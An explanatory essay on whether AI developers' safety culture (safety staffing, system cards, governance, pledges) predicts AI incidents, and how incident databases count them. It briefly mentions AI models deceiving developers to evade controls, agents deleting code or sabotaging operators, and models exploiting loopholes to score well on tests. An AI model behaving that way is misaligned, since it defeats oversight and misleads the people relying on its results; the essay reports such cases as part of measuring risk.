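# Safety culture in AI labs and the prediction of incidents

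## What safety culture is, and what predicting incidents would mean

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how an organisation weighs safety against speed, cost and output. The term comes from nuclear power, and researchers have since applied it to aviation, medicine, heavy industry and, more recently, AI developers (or "labs"), the companies that train and release artificial intelligence models. Outsiders cannot observe a developer's internal meetings, so they judge its safety culture by visible features, such as how many people work on safety, whether the company publishes a system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), who has formal power over a launch, and what the founders have promised. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has an expert panel grade developers on their safety practices twice a year. Whether such features help predict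 the harm that a developer's systems go on to cause is a separate, mostly empirical question.

Suppose developer A employs a large safety team, publishes a full system card with every model, and has founders who publicly promised to be careful. Developer B has a handful of safety staff, publishes almost nothing, and has founders who talk mainly about speed. Most people would expect A's systems to cause fewer or milder incidents than B's next year. Whether they are right can depend on what "safety culture", "incident" and "predict" mean, because each term has more than one meaning.

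### Culture and climate

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, without defining it. The group then defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve, ahead of everything else. Many competing definitions have followed. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a page for the British rail industry, lists several, including "The way we do things around here".

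The nuclear group split safety culture into the framework that management builds and how staff respond to it. The framework resembles what AI developers describe on their websites. It includes a public statement that safety overrides production schedules where necessary, an independent internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior management, and enough money and experienced people that nobody has to rush safety work. But the group wrote that good practices are "not sufficient if applied mechanically". It also expected all organisations that read its list to reply that they already did everything on it, so it added a long appendix of questions for self-examination.

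Attitudes can't be observed directly, so the group proposed to judge them by their tangible signs, though it is unclear how far those signs can be trusted. *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (Guldenmund, 2010) uses a model from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, in which a culture has an outer layer of artefacts (things an observer can see), a layer of espoused values (what people say they believe) and a core of basic assumptions that members barely notice because everyone around them shares them. If this model is right, official claims in policy documents and answers to questionnaires are doubtful evidence about the core. At an AI lab, a system card would be an artefact and a founder's promise an espoused value, and either might or might not match the lab's basic assumptions.

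Researchers who want to quantify safety culture usually measure safety climate, which is what staff say in surveys about how much their workplace prioritizes safety. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, argue that workers form this view by watching which goal the company puts first when safety and speed conflict, and that they give more weight to what the company does than to what it says. If a supervisor tells workers to skip certain procedures whenever production falls behind, they learn that production comes first. Zohar (2019) gives survey questions about such conflicts, such as whether a worker named Joe was rewarded for meeting a deadline even though he broke some safety rules.

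Zohar and Luria also found that climate differed between work groups inside one company, because supervisors have some freedom in how they apply company rules. Company-wide climate affected how safely people behaved only through the climate in their own group. If AI developers are anything like this, Developer A could have an excellent climate in its safety team and a poor one in the product team that sets launch dates, and a headcount would not reveal the difference. The same two researchers' earlier work in army field units suggests a better measure. When safety and the mission conflicted, the share of a leader's decisions that favoured safety predicted the level of the unit's safety climate. The equivalent for a developer would be a record of disputed launches and who won each dispute, which companies don't normally publish.

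### Incidents, near misses and severity

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD counts a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, as a hazard.

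If an AI agent with access to a company's servers deletes the company's code, that is an incident. If the agent issues the same command but a permission check blocks it, that is a near miss. If the agent merely holds a permission it should never have had, that is a hazard, and no event has occurred yet.

The OECD's idea of harm is broad and includes psychological harm, financial loss, damage to reputation and copyright infringement during training. A safety team that mainly tests whether a model helps people build weapons will do little about copyright claims. So a prediction has to match a feature of safety culture to the kind of harm it could plausibly affect, and "A will have fewer incidents" is probably too coarse to test.

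Definitions also differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also counts them, whereas the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred. California's SB 53 takes an intermediate position. Its reportable events include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody has been hurt, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic risk.

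A large safety team notices more near misses than a small one, so if near misses count as incidents, A may look worse than B because it is paying attention. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. It is therefore safer to reserve "incident" for harm that happened and to treat near misses as a separate kind of evidence.

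An incident count is hard to interpret without knowing the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, measured in users, queries or hours of agent work. Suppose lab A has 500 million users and 100 incidents in a year, while lab B has 10 million users and 20 incidents. Lab A has five times as many incidents, but its incident rate (incidents divided by exposure) is 0.2 per million users, a tenth of lab B's rate of 2.

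Then there is severity. Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of both the probability of an event and the gravity of its consequences, and they mark off serious incidents (a death, for example, or irreversible disruption of infrastructure) and disasters, which may overwhelm a community's capacity to cope. In the simplest form,

expected harm per unit of exposure = incident rate × average severity.

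Predicting fewer incidents is different from predicting milder ones. A developer with 50 incidents per billion hours of use, at an average cost of $10,000, causes $500,000 of harm over those hours. One with 5 incidents at an average of $1 million causes $5 million, which is ten times the harm from a tenth of the incidents. A safety team that concentrates on catastrophic misuse might reduce severity without changing the everyday incident rate.

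### Three meanings of "predict"

In the weakest sense, safety culture predicts incidents if developers' safety practices and incident records are correlated at a single point in time. But incidents can also change safety practices, which can reverse the expected correlation. For example, a developer may hire safety staff in response to an embarrassing failure, in which case the developers with the biggest safety teams could have the worst records.

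A forecast uses one year's practices to estimate the next year's incidents. Safety researchers use the term "leading indicator" for something they measure before accidents happen in the hope of forecasting them. To be useful, the forecast should be more accurate than assuming that next year will resemble last year, adjusted for growth in use.

In the strongest sense, predicting incidents means estimating a causal effect, such as how A's incidents would change if A halved its safety team and changed nothing else. Nobody can observe the same company both with and without the cut, so the estimate has to come from an experiment or from a comparison good enough to replace one. People easily slip into causal language. Griffin and Curcuruto, for example, write in a review of the field that safety climate improves safety outcomes in healthcare, mining, transport and other industries. "Improves" is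 a causal claim, and a correlation between survey scores and accident counts would not be enough to support it.

A feature of an AI developer can predict incidents well without preventing any. In a hypothetical market, AI systems cause 1 incident per million hours of use by banks and law firms, which have staff who check the output, and 5 per million hours of use by the general public. System cards have no effect on safety, but banks and law firms insist on seeing one before they buy. Developer A publishes cards and gets 90% of its use from banks and law firms, so its rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 incidents per million hours. Developer B publishes none and gets 10% of its use from them, so its rate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6. The presence of a system card would predict next year's incidents very well. But if B started publishing cards and kept the same customers, its rate would stay at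 4.6.

Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. An insurer setting a premium or a hospital choosing a supplier can use a forecast without knowing why it works. A regulator who wants to require every developer to publish system cards needs the causal claim, as does a developer deciding whether to spend another million on safety staff.

### How each feature might work, and how it might fail

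The argument for safety staff is the simplest. People whose job is to look for faults will find some before release, and if they can delay the release, engineers can fix the faults before anyone gets hurt. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the history of industrial disasters for lessons about AI, recommends senior posts for safety staff and a workplace that rewards habitual critics. The power to delay matters because a team that can only advise will find the same faults and then see the model ship with them. The size of the team therefore indicates how many faults the company is likely to know about, but is a poor guide to how many it fixes.

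A company that has to fill in a system card has to run the tests, because it cannot honestly report results it doesn't have, and publishing the card lets outsiders object. Kroll and colleagues are sceptical. They count model-focused documentation and audits among the rituals that organisations perform without asking how they lead to safe outcomes. Their account of the Boeing 737 MAX-8 shows how paperwork can mislead. Under business pressure, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker aircraft. The airliner's version differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. System cards have a similar weakness, because they mostly report how a model behaved in tests, while the harm happens in a product with particular users and tools.

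Governance, if it works, does so by giving the power to stop a launch to someone who won't lose their job or bonus for using it. This power is easy to write into a company's charter, but a board can only act on risks it hears about. Kroll and colleagues recount that before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, some people among NASA's scattered teams and contractors knew that the rubber seals could fail in the cold, but the organisation never put that knowledge together. Even a board that hears of a risk may allow the launch if its members have come to share management's view of what a delay would cost.

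Founders' promises are the easiest of the four features to produce and the hardest to assess. They could work through recruitment, because people who worry about safety apply to a company that says it worries too, and then object if it changes course. A public promise is also harder to back out of later. But it demands little of the founders until a competitor is about to release first. If Zohar and Luria are right about how staff read priorities, employees will learn more from what the company does that week than from its founding documents. Sincere concern does not guarantee a good result either. Kroll and colleagues describe a model for allocating extra care to high-risk patients that underestimated Black patients' needs, even though its developers were explicitly worried about bias. The developers had used past healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need and failed to see that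 Black patients in the United States spend far less for equivalent conditions.

A developer that trusts all these precautions may also release more capable models or sell into riskier settings, such as hospitals. The incident rate could then rise even if each precaution works as intended.

### High reliability and normal accidents

These mechanisms relate to an older disagreement about whether organisations can prevent accidents in complicated systems at all. In the 1980s a group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied why aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations had so few disasters. They credited the habits of staff in these high-reliability organisations, who treat small errors as warnings, keep backups, and let the person who knows most make the decision in an emergency, whatever their rank. If this theory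 applies to AI, culture makes a real difference and A should do better than B, provided that A has these habits as well as the staff and the documents.

The sociologist Charles Perrow had taken a gloomier view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in some systems, parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and processes run too fast for anyone to step in. Small failures in such systems will eventually combine into a large one, he thought, however careful the operators are, and added safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity. Wei and Heim apply the theory to general-purpose AI and conclude that severe incidents are inevitable over time. On this view, A's precautions may reduce ordinary failures, in which one part breaks that somebody should have checked. For the rare severe incident, the complexity of the systems and the amount of use would matter more than the company's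 culture. Whichever developer built the system, there is much more time to catch a mistake when a person reads a chatbot's answers before acting than when an agent acts by itself on thousands of machines.

Kroll and colleagues take from Perrow the idea that failure is a normal behaviour of a complex system, and note that accidents happen even when every component works to its specification. But they do not share his fatalism. In the disasters they examine, people knew of the hazards beforehand but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons that an organisation can at least partly change. They expect better organisation to reduce risk but never remove it. For A and B, that would mean a difference in incident rates that shows up over many small incidents, but we would be much less confident about which will have the next very bad one.

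## How developers' staffing, release documents, governance and pledges are measured

Developers A and B were easy to compare because their numbers were hypothetical. For real companies, outsiders have to find the numbers, and most of the information comes from the companies themselves. A few journalists, academics and non-profits have turned it into headcounts, scores and grades.

### Safety staff

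AI developers don't publish how many people they employ on safety. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked for figures, and when the companies declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 people working full time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* That is about 3.4%. Olson (2026) calls the result a "rough estimate" in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*.

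The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included security staff, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who look for faults to earn bounties, and fellows on temporary contracts. But it could find only people with some trace online, and Olson accepts that it probably missed some. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said that it spreads safety work across its main teams, so the estimate of 119 for the company left out many people whose daily work is to reduce risk.

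The objection is reasonable, even though Anthropic has an obvious interest in a higher number, because the share depends heavily on how safety work is defined. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees. Forty of them, or 2%, study how to keep future models under control. Another 60 build filters and investigate abuse of the current product, and including them raises the share to 5%. Adding 80 security staff raises it to 9%. Another 400 engineers each spend a quarter of their time on safety tests, which is equivalent to 100 full-time jobs and raises the share to 14%. All four figures are defensible, so a comparison between developers is of little use unless someone has applied the same definition to each. The right definition also depends on the harm. The 60 people who work on filters and abuse matter most for a chatbot that encourages self-harm, while the 40 researchers may matter more for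 an agent that sabotages its operator.

The Future of Life Institute surveys developers, asking how many full-time technical staff work in each safety research team, with each person counted once. It also asks them to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes the answers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, which was "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but none of the three gave headcounts. The only comparative count is therefore the one that Glass.ai pieced together from public profiles.

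One could count papers instead of people. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share of each company's published research, but its author warns that this share is a dubious measure of the company's devotion to safety. A company that publishes its safety research and keeps its other research secret would look far more devoted to safety than it is.

Even an accurate headcount of safety staff goes out of date. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026).

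A headcount also doesn't show whether a team can delay a launch or has enough computing power to run its experiments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of such authority or resources in the documents of 16 companies. To pass, a company had to identify a trust and safety team (the staff who deal with abuse of a product) and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot developer, passed. OpenAI came first in the study overall but failed this test, perhaps only because it hadn't written down what its team could do.

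### Release documents

A developer can publish a system card late, or publish one on time that contains little. Most scores check whether a card exists or what it contains, and timing gets much less attention.

The timing of a system card matters because people start using a new model in the days after launch. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card (Google's name for a system card), and explained the delay by calling the release experimental. A year-end check that recorded only whether a card existed would have given Google full marks despite the delay. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without any system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

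A card that comes out on launch day can also be too late to help with an incident inside the company, because staff may already be using the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their safety tests only after its own staff had begun to use the model widely.

The most thorough measure of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each describing something a company could disclose about its main model. The indicators cover the resources that went into the model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The average score was about 40. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and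 the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers changed the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them stricter. They also added new companies, some of which scored badly. Among the companies scored in both years, Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. Stricter indicators might fully explain the small drops. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

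The earlier rise in the average, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, had a similar problem. In 2023 the researchers used only public information. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the average company disclosed in its report new information relevant to 16.6 indicators. Wan and colleagues accept that a company's score depends a good deal on how much effort it puts into the exercise. In 2025 they had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

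The three companies at the top (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. If transparent developers turn out to have fewer incidents, the reason may be the type of customer they serve, as with the banks and law firms in the earlier example.

Much of the transparency score also has little to do with safety. Thirty-four of the 100 indicators concern resources such as training data and computing power. Companies usually disclose that they tested for risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests. This is a serious gap because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being any safer.

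The card may also describe a slightly different model from the one people use. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, and that the model card summary did not mention them. The changes may well have been harmless.

A full card doesn't guarantee a careful launch either. David Robinson used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. After leaving, he wrote that the company was not achieving the level of care he thought necessary as it moved from one launch to the next, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

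### Governance

The AI Safety Index is the main attempt to grade how developers govern themselves, although it covers much more. The latest edition, from summer 2026, assesses nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, outside tests and the survey.

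Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise. They graded against an absolute standard, so every company could get an A or an F. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

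| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | No |
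| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The large gaps in this table are probably meaningful, but the small ones aren't. If one of four reviewers raised a company's grade in one domain from a D to a D+, a difference of 0.3 points, its domain score would rise by 0.075 and its overall score by about 0.0125. That would be enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Some differences also look larger as letter grades. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and the institute's text calls its grade a C+ while the tables show a C. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how closely the reviewers agreed.

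Three of the four indicators in the governance grade concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and whether staff can in practice raise concerns safely. The fourth is whether the company's legal structure enforceably puts safety ahead of profit. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers also thought that several companies' conduct fell short of their policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy on paper but had enforced an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company.

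Knowing who can stop a launch would be more useful for predicting incidents. The reviewers covered this mainly under safety frameworks, and they were critical. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can overrule it. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether any internal body can halt a release without top executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions, and xAI's does not specify who makes them. These findings come from published rules, and a safety chief could have more or less power in practice than the rules suggest.

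The institute acknowledges that its staff can't verify what companies tell them and have to assume that official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that they often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. The institute's staff write that their method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture", so the grades may be a poor measure of it.

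Incidents also affect the grades. The summer 2026 edition added an indicator for major safety incidents and companies' responses to them, and the reviewers marked companies down for real harms, including xAI for Grok's sexualised images of minors. If someone later finds that companies with low overall grades have had more incidents, this will be partly because the incidents lowered the grades. A fair test would leave out the "current harms" domain and use only grades from before the incidents.

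Critics have also questioned the graders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. That could influence what they look for, although it doesn't obviously favour one company over another. Mistral objects to the method. It releases its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and it told Axios that the method penalises companies that work this way. Mistral is right that its customers take some of the relevant precautions, but this doesn't explain why it has no published safety framework. Customers who skip the extra controls will also be using the model as Mistral released it.

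### Pledges

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test models before release, protect the weights from theft and report publicly on safety. Wang and colleagues broke these commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each got 66.7%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. Only the lower figure can be right, because none of the other five companies scored above 66.7%, so the average can't exceed 20.8%.

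The researchers based the 53.3% only on what companies had published about themselves, so it isn't the share of promises that companies kept. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence. A company could protect its weights very well and still score zero because it doesn't describe its security in public, and keeping quiet about it may be sensible. Scores could also be too high, because the researchers ignored leaks and press reports. A company that described a practice and then quietly dropped it could keep the point. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even where a company did other things that worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

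The 16 companies averaged 92.2% on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, but only half of them made models that produce either, and most of the rest passed because they had nothing to label. Other indicators were so vague that scorers had to use their own judgement. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them. Since companies passed about half of all items, random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, so the observed agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement.

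A company can also keep a pledge without changing what it does. Companies that already tested their models before release could sign the pledge, carry on as before and be counted as keeping it. Wang and colleagues did not estimate what the companies would have done without the pledge.

Promises by single companies can be more precise, which makes it easier to see when they are broken. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The pledge was more specific than most safety pledges but less generous than it sounds, because if a company's computing power grows tenfold, 20% of the original amount is only 2% of the new total. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and people familiar with its work told reporters that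 it had never received anything close to the promised share. Outsiders couldn't have checked this, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its computing power.

Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause unilaterally if its safeguards failed to keep up with its models. In February 2026 it weakened this to a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause.

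The companies' main reason is competition. They argue that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, less careful companies will build the most capable models and the world will be no safer. The argument has some merit, but the original promise was supposed to apply in exactly that situation, since a company rarely needs a promise to make it stop when it loses nothing by stopping. One of the institute's reviewers complained that Anthropic's retreat had weakened safety frameworks throughout the industry, because each company can now point to the others. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. OpenAI has endorsed a similar idea. Both proposals would require several well-funded developers in different countries to stop at the same time and in a way that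 others could verify, and neither company has offered to go first.

Founders' personal statements are harder still to score. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That July he announced xAI, a new developer. He did not strictly break a promise, because the letter was a request to the whole industry, which had declined it. But his signature was a poor predictor of how xAI would treat safety, since the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

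A company can also improve its record of kept promises by promising less. For example, Anthropic's new pause policy will be easier to follow than its old one. Audits have the same problem. Under SB 315, a law passed in Illinois, auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is good. A developer with a demanding framework and one lapse would do worse than a developer whose framework required almost nothing.

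### Agreement between the measures

If these measures captured the same underlying quality, they should rank companies in a similar order, but the scores overlap for only a few companies.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, 2026 | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 80.0% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 83.3% | Middle group |
| Google | 2.01 | 76.7% | Middle group |
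| Meta | 1.32 | 66.7% | Middle group |
| xAI | 0.65 | Not scored | Bottom group |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Not scored | Middle group |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not scored | Bottom group |
| IBM | Not scored | 53.3% | Top group |

The three measures agree on some developers. Meta comes last of the big four American developers on all three, though its transparency score is still in the middle group, and xAI and Mistral do badly on every measure that includes them. The measures disagree on other developers. OpenAI is first of the four on commitments, second on the AI Safety Index and third on transparency. IBM has the highest transparency score on record but a mediocre score on commitments. DeepSeek fails the AI Safety Index but is in the same transparency group as Anthropic. The results differ most for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. Its six members took the top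 six places on the White House commitments, but the five that Wan and colleagues scored were all in the middle group on transparency.

The measures cover different years and subjects, so we should expect some disagreement. Where they agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores are not independent. All three draw heavily on the same company documents, which gives developers with large communications departments an advantage. The commitments study also borrowed its method from the transparency project, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

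Nearly all of these measures rest on self-report, which can be misleading. Even Glass.ai's headcount depends largely on how employees describe their jobs online. When the Future of Life Institute asked developers how fully they had implemented their safety frameworks, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said the work was still in progress. The reviewers nevertheless gave OpenAI's framework a higher grade than Google DeepMind's. The answers and the grades measure different things, since a company can fully implement a weak framework, but a ranking based only on the answers would have put OpenAI last of the four.

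Independent tests of the models avoid this problem, but a company's position in them depends on which test and which model we pick. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs a public tracker of how models behave as agents, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. When Gray Swan tested whether models would exploit loopholes to get a good score without doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. These results also describe only the product, so they don't show whether anyone at the company had the power to hold it back.

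Errors in the measures affect any later comparison with incidents. If the errors are random, they make a real relationship look weaker than it is. In the simplest case,

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences in practice. If the true correlation between good practice and low incident rates were 0.6, and half the variation in the grades came from something else, we would observe a correlation of about 0.42. With nine companies, it would be hard to distinguish that from chance. And the errors are probably not random, because a company that is open about its safety practices may also be more open about its incidents. It would then get better grades and also appear to have more incidents than a secretive competitor with the same true record.

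## How AI incidents are recorded, attributed to developers and turned into rates

Researchers count AI incidents using entries in public databases, because nobody outside the AI companies can count the companies' incidents directly. Most entries are based on news stories. Many incidents are never recorded, and others are recorded with an uncertain date or without the developer's name.

### From event to database entry

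Suppose a chatbot makes up three cases when a lawyer asks it for precedents, and the lawyer cites them in court. Lawyers have made similar mistakes. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses the example of a bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated errors.

An AI incident is recorded only if somebody notices the error. If a lawyer catches false AI-generated citations before filing them, there is no incident, and if nobody ever checks them, there may be harm but no record of it. Errors in court filings are more likely to be noticed than most, because the other side has a good reason to look for them. A job applicant rejected by a biased model may never learn that a model was involved. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, also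 describe harms spread so thinly that no single victim can see them, such as the effect of a recommendation algorithm on political debate. Developers miss errors too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Then somebody has to make the error public. A journalist is more likely to write about it if the law firm is famous. If the error only cost a client money, the firm may settle quietly. Developers rarely supply the missing information. The AI Incident Database began to tag official responses from the companies involved in 2023, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one.

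Next, somebody has to submit the article to a database. Anyone can, but Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent in one report, while a handful had sent in hundreds. The most active were current or former editors of the database. Its contents therefore depend partly on what a few people happened to read.

An editor then decides whether the event qualifies. Atherton and McGregor's rules require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a near miss, and at least one adequate source. The editor also asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors do not investigate whether the allegations are true.

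An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously, the event counts when a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. A developer whose safeguards work will therefore have fewer entries than one that relies on bystanders to step in, which is what we'd want from a comparison of developers.

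If ten newspapers cover our lawyer and a judge later fines him, the editor adds the articles and the fine to the same entry. Richards and colleagues found between 1 and 58 reports per incident. Merging reports stops heavy coverage from inflating the count, but it hides how many people an incident harmed. In the Netherlands, officials who relied partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, and many children ended up in foster care. That scandal counts as one entry in the database, the same as a court filing with invented citations. Editors can also create separate entries for a long campaign, such as a disinformation operation, and a notable event within it.

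Finally, the editor dates the incident, preferably to the day the harm occurred. If nobody can establish that day, the editor may use the date of a lawsuit or of the first news report. An incident from 2023 that comes to light through a 2025 lawsuit could therefore be dated 2025. This is a problem for forecasting incidents from safety practices, because a harm may seem to follow a change in practice that it really came before.

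### The main databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 962 incidents when Richards and colleagues downloaded it in March 2025, and 1,256 by that November. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository works in a similar way and held hundreds of incidents in 2025. Its definition of an incident requires that the event "becomes public", so it excludes events that are successfully covered up.

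The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find cases in the news in many languages. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average reached 326 a month. That pace would give about 3,900 a year, almost 11 times the AIID's total for 2025. Stanford HAI considers the AIID's hand-checked records higher quality, but notes that they arrive more slowly and lean towards English-language media and prominent cases.

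The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a large language model to sort the AIID's reports by cause, type of harm and severity, and does not collect incidents of its own. Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker, told TIME that the AIID's lack of structure makes it "very, very difficult" to see trends across the whole dataset.

| Database | How cases get in | What it includes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | The public submits reports and editors review them | Alleged harm and near misses | 1,256 incidents (November 2025) |
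| AIAAIC | The public submits reports and editors review them | Public events that cause or could cause harm | Hundreds of incidents (2025) |
| OECD monitor | Software searches the news | Incidents and hazards | About 326 a month (early 2026) |
| MIT tracker | A language model classifies AIID reports | Same as the AIID | 1,600 incidents (2026) |

All four depend heavily on the press. If one developer has the most incidents in all four, this may only mean that journalists write about that developer the most.

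### Rising counts and rising risk

The AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey of the field, reports 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives a count of 149 for 2023 and cites the rise as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment. These counts are poor evidence for that claim, though it may be true.

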